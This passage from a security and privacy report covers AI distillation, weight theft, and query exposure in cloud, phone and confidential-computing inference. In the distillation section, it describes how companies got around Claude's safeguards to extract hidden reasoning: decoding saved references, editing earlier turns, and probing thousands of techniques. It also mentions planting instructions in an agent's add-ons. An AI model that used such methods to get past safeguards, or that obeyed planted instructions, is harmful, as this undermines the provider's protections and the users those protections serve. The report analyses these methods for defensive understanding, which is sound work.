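| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
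| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly used proxy services that resell it. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and trained its Qwen models on the results. Claude's interface returns a coded reference that it can look up later, instead of the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations.

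The counts measure traffic, not how much ability a student model gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI named Chinese firms early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In February, Google's threat intelligence group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

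The Chinese government rejects these accusations. Its embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported. The Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary. The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

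Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, because they come from its own logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, which is the kind of evidence a provider would have. The US advisory supports the general accusation, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had already been released at the start of that year.

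### Defending the interface

Rate limits cap the number of queries from each account. They can't protect a logistic regression that an attacker can extract with 41 queries, and large campaigns avoid them by using many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit of 100 a day would have made this harder by requiring about 30,000 accounts, but a single proxy network that Anthropic found was already running more than 20,000. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. They noted that to catch an attacker with many accounts, the provider would have to pool the queries of all its customers, which creates a privacy risk.

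Account checks are meant to make those accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and bans those who fail. But attackers also use access keys stolen from real customers, and bans alone have had limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Detection software looks for patterns across accounts. A single request to analyse some data is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts can reveal an attempt to copy the model. Zhipu's behaviour suggests that such safeguards can work. It tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards its employees judged to be weaker. However, attackers can test the defences to find techniques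 that get through. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

For language models, coarser output means showing less of the reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and a newer safeguard stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its full reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the data are reasoning tokens. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), gives a false-positive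 rate below 0.1%. Depending on how Anthropic defines the rate, this means either that fewer than 0.1% of the system's alarms are false or that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger one.

This is the strongest published result for any defence against distillation, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Attackers can also still train on ordinary answers. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that purchased conversations are much harder to stop than direct attacks, because the buyer never contacts the provider.

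The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that models trained on those answers learn less. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

### Stealing the weights themselves

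An intruder or employee who copies the weights gets white-box access to the original model and all its abilities, including those no query has ever used. Someone who distills the model has to supply a base model, chips and training, and the student is likely to be least reliable on subjects the queries didn't cover. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation, Axios reported.

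The two kinds of copy also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic warns that its protections don't carry over to a distilled model but that dangerous abilities can, even when the exchanges used for training contain little about biology or hacking. A stolen copy would keep any refusals the owner trained into it, though the thief could remove them with further training. It would lack the separate filters that run on the owner's servers.

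The best-known leaks of weights came from people who had legitimate access to them. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Insiders have also taken secrets other than weights. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's data centres and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

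*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and most insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Among other measures, the report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software through which staff use the weights.

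Anthropic described some of its measures in May 2025, when it tightened security for its most capable models, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. Access to the weights requires approval from a second person, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit helps because large models take a long time to copy at a restricted speed. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would hardly help the skin company, whose 20-megabyte model could be copied in 20 seconds.

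## Who can read a query: cloud and phone compared

Keeping a model on a server hides its weights from customers, but every customer's queries must then go to that server. Suppose the skin company adds a chat feature to its app. A patient photographs a mole and types a question, and a large language model that the company rents from OpenAI writes the answer. Several companies handle the photo and question in readable form, and some of them keep copies.

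### The route through the cloud

Many apps contain code from other companies that counts clicks, shows ads or reports crashes. On Android phones and iPhones, this code normally runs as part of the app and has the same permissions, so it could read the photo and the question before the app encrypts them. Contracts and privacy laws restrict what those companies may collect, but the operating system doesn't separate their code from the developer's.

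The app then usually sends the query to the skin company's own server, which decrypts it, adds instructions for the model and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. The company can log the query at this point. How long it keeps the log depends on its privacy policy and the law where it operates, and the patient has no technical way to check.

Another company may decrypt the query before it reaches the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Your data*, the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's dedicated US and European addresses.

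OpenAI itself keeps most prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The app can leave further copies at OpenAI, depending on which functions the developer uses:

| Function | Abuse-monitoring logs | Other stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat completions | 30 days | None by default, apart from cached intermediate values for up to 24 hours |
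| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations | Until deletion | Until deletion |
| Uploaded files | 30 days | Until deletion |
| Audio transcription | None | None |

OpenAI doesn't train its models on this data unless the customer agrees. The customer here is the skin company, so the patient doesn't make that choice or see which settings apply.

If OpenAI approves a business's request for zero data retention, it leaves the business's prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, with some exceptions. Even under zero retention, OpenAI scans submitted images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for a person to examine. If the scanner wrongly flagged a photo of a child's mole that a parent had submitted through a skin app, a reviewer would see the photo. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for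 particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep conversations that its software flags and have people read them.

The company that owns the servers can read the query in memory while the model runs, unless special hardware prevents it. The answer then travels back through the same companies that handled the query. It may reveal more than the query did, for example by naming a suspected disease.

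### Court orders

A court can order a company to keep queries beyond its usual retention limit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations to see how often the answers reproduced those articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 the court ordered it to keep output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including those of deleted chats. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most apps built on OpenAI's models. It didn't affect businesses with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep. The duty to save new conversations ended in September 2025.

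The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026). In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over this anonymised sample, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Сизов writes that OpenAI handed over the sample in December, allegedly with so much removed that the court called it unusable.

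An OpenAI engineer also reportedly testified in April 2026 that the company had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit, and used them internally to look for copyright infringement. If so, few users would have known that OpenAI was using anonymised copies of their conversations this way.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing its search tools, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. At the start of November, publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

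Most of the people whose conversations are in the sample are not parties to the lawsuit. Removing their names helps, but details such as a rare diagnosis and a home town can still identify someone. Deleting logs sooner would protect them better, but it would destroy what the plaintiffs regard as evidence.

### Keys and databases that developers leave open

To use a rented model, an app needs an access key, which works like a password. Some developers put the key in the app, where anyone who unpacks the app can copy it as easily as they could copy an unprotected model. That person can then run queries at the developer's expense and may be able to open files that the app has stored with the provider. Keeping the key on the developer's server prevents this, but every query then passes through that server in readable form.

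In 2025 the news site Cybernews searched about 156,000 iPhone apps and found more than 815,000 keys and other secrets in their code. In early 2026 it examined 38,630 Android apps with AI features, and 72% contained at least one secret. Keys to language models were comparatively rare. Most of the secrets related to Google's cloud services, and many such identifiers are harmless on their own, so the 72% figure overstates how many apps put conversations at risk.

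Unsecured databases have exposed users' conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. A year later, 404 Media reported that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models. The developer had misconfigured Firebase, Google's hosted database service. The researcher checked 200 iPhone apps and found the same kind of mistake in 103. A model provider's retention limit does not prevent such leaks, because the app keeps its own copies.

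### What encrypted answers reveal

Encryption hides the words of an answer from a network observer but reveals the answer's length, because it adds a constant number of bytes to each message. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs answers from these lengths. Suppose an answer begins "Try applying some cream", and each message repeats the whole answer so far. With 100 bytes of overhead per message, the observer sees messages of 103, 112, 117 and 123 bytes. The differences of 9, 5 and 6 bytes are the lengths of the last three tokens in characters, including the space before each word.

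Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. In one of the researchers' examples, a sentence missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five, can be completed in 795,600 ways. They therefore trained a language model on GPT-4's answers to turn lengths into sentences. GPT-4 uses stock phrases, which make its answers easier to predict. A second model reconstructed each later sentence, using the one before it as context.

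In a test on 10,000 answers, the reconstruction had roughly the right topic for 55% of first sentences and was very close to the original for 29%. The abstract presents these as results for whole responses, but the whole-response figures were 38% and 5%. The standard for the right topic was also loose, since one reconstruction met it despite replacing "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation". On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 18% to 53%.

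An observer can learn the topic of an encrypted query without reading its words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one subject, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. They wrote 100 versions of a question on this subject and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. The final test used versions of the question that were not in the training data.

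Their score combines the share of target conversations that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Random guessing would score about 50% on this data, and a perfect classifier 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models. (The text of the paper puts this number at 17, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

Real surveillance is harder, because few people ask about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an observer could catch a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. The data are too limited to confirm this. If a classifier wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 unrelated conversations, it would raise five false alarms for each correct one, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. An experiment with fewer than 12,000 unrelated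 questions could easily miss an error that rare.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account for the public, lists possible attackers, such as a government with access to an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each message. Providers can also send tokens in larger groups or insert fake messages, though fake messages double or triple the traffic.

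Each of these defences lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the paper's main comparison. Random text, for example, lowered it from 97.5% to 92.9% for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft still considers the remaining risk no longer practical, and the paper's other results support that judgement. In an earlier test of the same model, the best classifier scored 93.4%, but McDonald and Bar Or projected that only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct if it were set to catch a tenth of the rare target conversations.

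*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping have made Weiss and colleagues' attack ineffective. It also proposes a more active approach: planting instructions in an AI agent's add-ons so that its traffic forms patterns an observer can decode. Passive attacks still work on unprotected traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) guessed which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. But they ran ten open models on their own machines and used only ten prompts per category, so the result is weak evidence about new questions sent to a commercial service that pads its messages.

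Techniques that speed up a model can give an observer more clues. In speculative decoding, the number of tokens that arrive together depends on how many of the small model's guesses the large model accepts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* excerpts experiments in which an observer identified which of 50 prompts a user had sent, even when the settings made the answers more random. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing.

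A patient can avoid most of this exposure by using a service that sends each answer in one piece. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN) as extra protection. A VPN hides the patient's choice of service from the café's Wi-Fi, but it largely preserves the sizes and timing of the messages. McDonald and Bar Or note that earlier researchers used such patterns to identify websites people visited over VPNs, so using one may not prevent the attack.

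### Shared prompt caches

Many providers temporarily cache the intermediate values that a language model computes from a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so that the answer starts sooner. If two customers share a cache, one can tell from an unusually fast answer that someone else recently sent the same text.

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account and then, from a second account, a prompt with the same first 95%. They repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for 250 entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as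 search. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The attack can confirm a guess, but Gu and colleagues could not use it to read unknown prompts. To extract a prompt token by token, they needed to detect the tiny time saved by one more matching token. They also could not repeat a measurement reliably, because each guess may enter the cache. They think forms with standard wording and only a few private details might be easier targets.

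Providers now generally keep their customers' caches separate. OpenAI's *API prompt caching* and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* rule out sharing between organisations. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* rules out sharing between Azure subscriptions, and Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* rules it out between projects that use Claude. By default, Anthropic's caches last five minutes and caches for OpenAI's newer models last at least 30 minutes. Each reuse extends the time.

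This separation doesn't protect the skin company's patients from one another, because all their queries go through the company's single account. One patient could submit a guess and try to find out whether another had sent the same text. OpenAI warns developers about this and lets them assign a separate cache key to each user. Guessing is also harder with its newer models, because automatic caching saves a prompt up to the end of a message, so the attacker has to guess the whole message exactly.

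Some researchers have proposed sharing the cache but delaying fast answers so that they look slow. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a way around this defence. A server works through waiting requests in steps, each with a fixed budget of tokens. If a text is in the cache, the server doesn't have to process it again and reaches the requests behind it sooner. On one idle test server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

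The attacker places the guess between two groups of their own small requests and counts how many steps those requests take. Delaying the answer to the guess doesn't hide the result. On a server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt was usually enough for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attack reported "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't.

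These tests ran on the researchers' own servers. The attack also needs a brief moment when no other request joins the queue, which may be rare on a busy service. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of users who need protection from the others, although this loses some of the savings.

### Leaks between customers on shared systems

Faults in shared software can expose queries directly. In March 2023, a bug in a database library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in NVIDIA software that many cloud companies use to keep customers' programs separate on shared GPUs. A malicious customer could bypass this separation, take control of the machine and reach other customers' data. NVIDIA released a fix.

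Data can also remain in a GPU's memory after a program has finished with it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory before another program used it. On one AMD graphics card, a second program could recover about 181 megabytes for each query to a 7-billion-weight language model, which was enough to reconstruct the answer. The attacker had to be able to run a program on the same GPU.

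The flaw, called LeftoverLocals, affected certain GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. It did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, which dominate cloud AI. Apple and Qualcomm supply many of the GPUs in phones, so a malicious app on a phone could have been a greater danger than another customer in the cloud. Manufacturers have since fixed many of the affected devices.

### A query answered on the phone

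If the skin app runs its model on the phone, no provider can log the question, and a network observer has no streamed answer to analyse. The operating system still handles the photo, the typing and the screen. When an app uses Android's built-in model, the AICore system service also processes the query. According to Google's developer documentation, AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them and has no direct access to the internet. That assurance does not cover the app that sent the query.

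Other apps can't normally read the skin app's files, but users often grant permissions that get around this. If the skin app saves the photo to the phone's shared library, any app with access to the library can open it. A keyboard from another company receives the words as the patient types them. On Android, an app with accessibility permission, which is meant for uses such as reading text aloud, can read what is on the screen.

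Backups can copy the query off the phone without the developer doing anything. The phone may automatically upload a photo in the shared library to the patient's online photo collection. Android also backs up many apps' files, up to 25 megabytes per app, unless the developer turns this off. Recent versions of Android encrypt these backups with a key that depends on the phone's screen lock, so Google can't read them. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can give a court their contents. Patients can prevent this by turning on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys only on their own devices.

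Crash reports can also leak queries. They mainly show the developer which part of the program failed, but they can include log entries or fragments of memory. If the developer logs each question while debugging and forgets to remove that code, a crash could send the patient's question to the company that collects the reports.

The app can also deliberately upload the photo, the question or the result afterwards, since "on-device" describes only where the calculation takes place. Even a short usage record could reveal a diagnosis. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint in 2021 about Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies. Flo used analytics code from companies including Facebook and Google, and the names of the events it sent them revealed that particular users were pregnant.

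Neither Android nor iOS normally asks the user before letting an app connect to the internet, and developers write their own privacy summaries for the app stores. A patient can put the phone in flight mode and turn off Wi-Fi to check that the model works offline. But the app could store the result and upload it when the connection returns, so it is better to also watch its network traffic after reconnecting.

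## Cloud inference that its operator is meant to be unable to read

When a question is too hard for the model on the phone, the phone sends it to a server, which needs the unencrypted text to answer. Apple, Google and Meta have built cloud services that are designed to keep this text from everyone but the user, including the companies' own staff. All three rely on attestation, a report, signed by the server's hardware, of the software the server is running. In Apple's version, the phone checks the report itself and sends nothing if the software is missing from a public log.

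### How Apple's servers handle a query

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. The original servers use Apple's own chips, including the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that iPhones also have. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the route of a query:

1. The phone asks for a server. A load balancer, which distributes the work, offers a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It knows which model the phone needs but not who is asking.
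2. The phone checks each server's attestation. The report contains fingerprints of all the software on the server, and these must match a release in the public log. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without outsiders noticing.
3. The phone encrypts the query so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it. The Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying a server's decryption key. The load balancer and other equipment along the way don't have the key.
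4. A relay run by another company forwards the query. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the query, while Apple's servers receive the query without the address.
5. The server decrypts the query, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple limits the service to genuine devices, but it must not learn which device sent which query. It therefore issues single-use tickets with blind signatures. The phone chooses a random number m as its ticket and disguises it with a second random number r. Apple signs the disguised ticket by raising it to a secret power d:

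(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod N)

The numbers e and N are public, and "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Raising r to the power e and then d gives r again, so the phone can divide by r to obtain mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the ticket arrives with a query, Apple can confirm that it is genuine but can't connect it to the phone that requested it, because Apple has never seen this signature before.

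Encrypting a request doesn't stop the server that processes it from keeping a copy, so Apple removed the usual ways of making one. The servers have no remote login or general logging system, and the only operational data that can leave them is a set of predefined measurements. Each restart also replaces the random key that encrypts the server's storage, making anything left there unreadable.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still extract data from a server, so it makes a particular person hard to target. The load balancer can't identify whose query it is handling, so it can't steer that person's queries to a compromised server. Each server can also decrypt only a small share of all queries.

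The log also makes it risky for Apple to run a version of the software that records queries, because that version would have to appear in it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry. A phone may therefore send queries to a server running a release that no outsider has yet inspected, and a malicious release might be discovered only after it had handled real queries.

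Inspection can also miss flaws. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation confirms which software is running, not that it is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Apple has published source code for some key components and offers $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a path traversal flaw that earned its finder $150,000. Flaws of this kind can let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. A server with this flaw would have passed attestation as long as it ran the published version.

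### Apple's models in Google's data centres

Apple developed its latest models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models, but this doesn't mean that queries go to Google's ordinary Gemini service. Apple designed two of its three server models for its own chips. Only the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. It handles complex reasoning and tasks in which it operates other software.

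Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, explains how the company extended its protections to servers it doesn't own. Phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. The servers' Intel processors have a TEE called TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the server). Google's Titan chip checks that the server has started correctly. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google server in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors.

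The software outside the protected virtual machine also matters, since it might be used to spy on what happens inside. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of this software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest queries may have had less protection than the finished design provides.

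### Google's and Meta's versions

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for AI features on its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar combination of attested servers, a relay run by another company, and anonymous tickets. The general-purpose servers use AMD's TEE, while the models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs).

The main difference is that a Pixel phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation. The phone has a public key built into its software, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts messages for a server only if that server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages computing tasks throughout Google's data centres. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

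Google states that user data is unavailable even to Google. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report on a 100-person-day review of the system that their employer, the security company NCC Group, carried out for Google. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but Google "as a whole organization" could still make Borg Prime approve a server that copied queries. They see no practical way to avoid this, because Google also builds the chips that process the unencrypted data. Google publishes fingerprints of its server software, but at launch it had only plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

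Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of messages through the relay might also, under certain conditions, reveal which user sent a query. They rated the flaw hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many other users hides the timing pattern.

Google's original design discards a user's data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a persistent memory that would follow users across their devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as a plan. Memories stored on a server can outlast the query, and their secrecy depends on who can use their encryption keys.

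Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, serves WhatsApp, whose messages are encrypted between users' phones. If a user asks for a summary of unread messages, the phone has to send the text of those messages to a model. The system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs that any cloud company can buy, not on chips Meta designed. As with Apple's system, the phone checks the attestation, but a company other than Meta keeps the log of approved software.

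| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips for one model | AMD processors and Google TPUs | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Who checks the attestation | The phone | Google's internal systems | The phone |
| Public record of the software | Fingerprints, then the software itself within 90 days | Fingerprints | Fingerprints in another company's log |

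### Confidential computing on GPUs

Older server TEEs couldn't extend their protection to a GPU, but NVIDIA's H100 can join the protected area. The GPU produces its own attestation, which the software in the processor's TEE checks before sending any data. The two then encrypt the data they exchange, because it passes through ordinary memory that the cloud host can read. The data are unencrypted inside the GPU, but the hardware blocks access from outside.

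Most of the extra time is spent encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. Loading a model takes longer because all its weights must be encrypted and transferred. After that, each query requires only a small transfer, and the GPU runs the model at almost its normal speed. In a 2024 test, researchers at Phala, a company that sells this kind of inference, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language model queries on an H100, and close to zero for large models and long texts.

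Small companies can now rent this hardware. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that sends text, images or audio to a model in Microsoft's cloud when the user's computer is too weak to run it. The app first checks that AMD signed the processor's report, which states what software the machine started, and checks the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's keys. It also rejects processors with outdated firmware, the low-level software that controls them. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version.

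As on a phone, a TEE can also protect the model owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose an arrangement in which the cloud host holds only encrypted weights, and a separate system releases the key to a server after checking the server's attestation. The skin company could therefore rent a GPU without giving the host a readable copy of its weights or its patients' photos. But the company's own code inside the TEE could still save the photos. To rule this out, the company would have to publish the code and have the app check the attestation. It could still keep the weights secret, because they are separate from the code.

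Cohere's Model Vault offers businesses cloud inference that Cohere is meant to be unable to read. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to release the full software as open source so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export customer data. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

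### Attacks through the memory modules

Server TEEs encrypt the data they store in memory. To save time and space, current Intel and AMD servers turn the same value at the same address into the same encrypted block every time. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and memory can't read a block directly, but can see when a value repeats at the same address.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploit memory encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket:

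| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed data in Intel's SGX; made a tampered virtual machine pass AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key from SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recovered Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a virtual machine under AMD's protection |

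Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its checks. The attacker then switches on the interposer, which redirects requests for protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls.

WireTap and TEE.fail only record the traffic. The attackers slow the memory down enough for cheap equipment to follow and use their control of the operating system to force the TEE's data out to memory. By comparing encrypted blocks with blocks whose contents they know, they can work out k, a secret number that the processor uses only once when it signs a report. If z is the fingerprint of the report, r and s are the two parts of its signature, and n is a public number, then the private signing key d is:

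d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

An attacker needs only one signature to recover the key, and can then sign false reports for a computer with no TEE. A phone that trusts those reports would encrypt its query to a key that the attacker holds. TEE.fail also used stolen Intel keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, so that a model could appear to run in a protected environment when it didn't.

Intel and AMD replied that these products were not designed to resist attacks with physical access to the memory. After TEE.fail, AMD said that it did not plan a fix. Stronger memory encryption is possible. Intel's early versions of SGX detected old data that an attacker had put back, but they protected only a small area of memory, far less than a large language model needs.

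All three attacks require physical access to the server and control of its main software. Outsiders rarely have this access, but the cloud host does, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the host. The protection is therefore more convincing against a rogue administrator working remotely than against a hosting company that wants to read its customers' data.

Apple's arrangement with Google should make a stolen Intel key less useful, because an attacker would also have to defeat the hardware ledger and the second vendor's attestation before a phone accepted an unprotected computer. Someone could still attack a genuine server, so Apple also tries to keep attackers from choosing whose queries that server receives.

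### What users still have to trust

A phone can verify a chip's signature but can't inspect the chip itself, so users have to trust the chip maker to build the hardware correctly and protect its signing keys. Apple designs the chips in its original servers, writes and approves the software, and operates the service. Outside researchers can check the published software, but Apple would still be in a strong position to falsify the hardware evidence. The servers at Google involve more companies, which makes collusion harder but also gives attackers more components to search for flaws.

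Auditors can check things that a phone can't, such as how a company handles new servers. Apple takes detailed images of the components in each server before sealing it and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. In Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines Apple's claims about its controls on this part of the system. The examination covers May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud. NCC Group's review of Google's system left out the AMD platform that much of the system depends on.

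A TEE also can't protect a query before the query reaches it. Miller describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. A prompt can leak from software that handles it on the way to the TEE or from the code inside, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a TEE.

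### Computing on encrypted or divided data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the server with a readable query. With homomorphic encryption, the phone encrypts the query and keeps the key. The server computes on the encrypted query and returns an encrypted answer, which only the phone can read.

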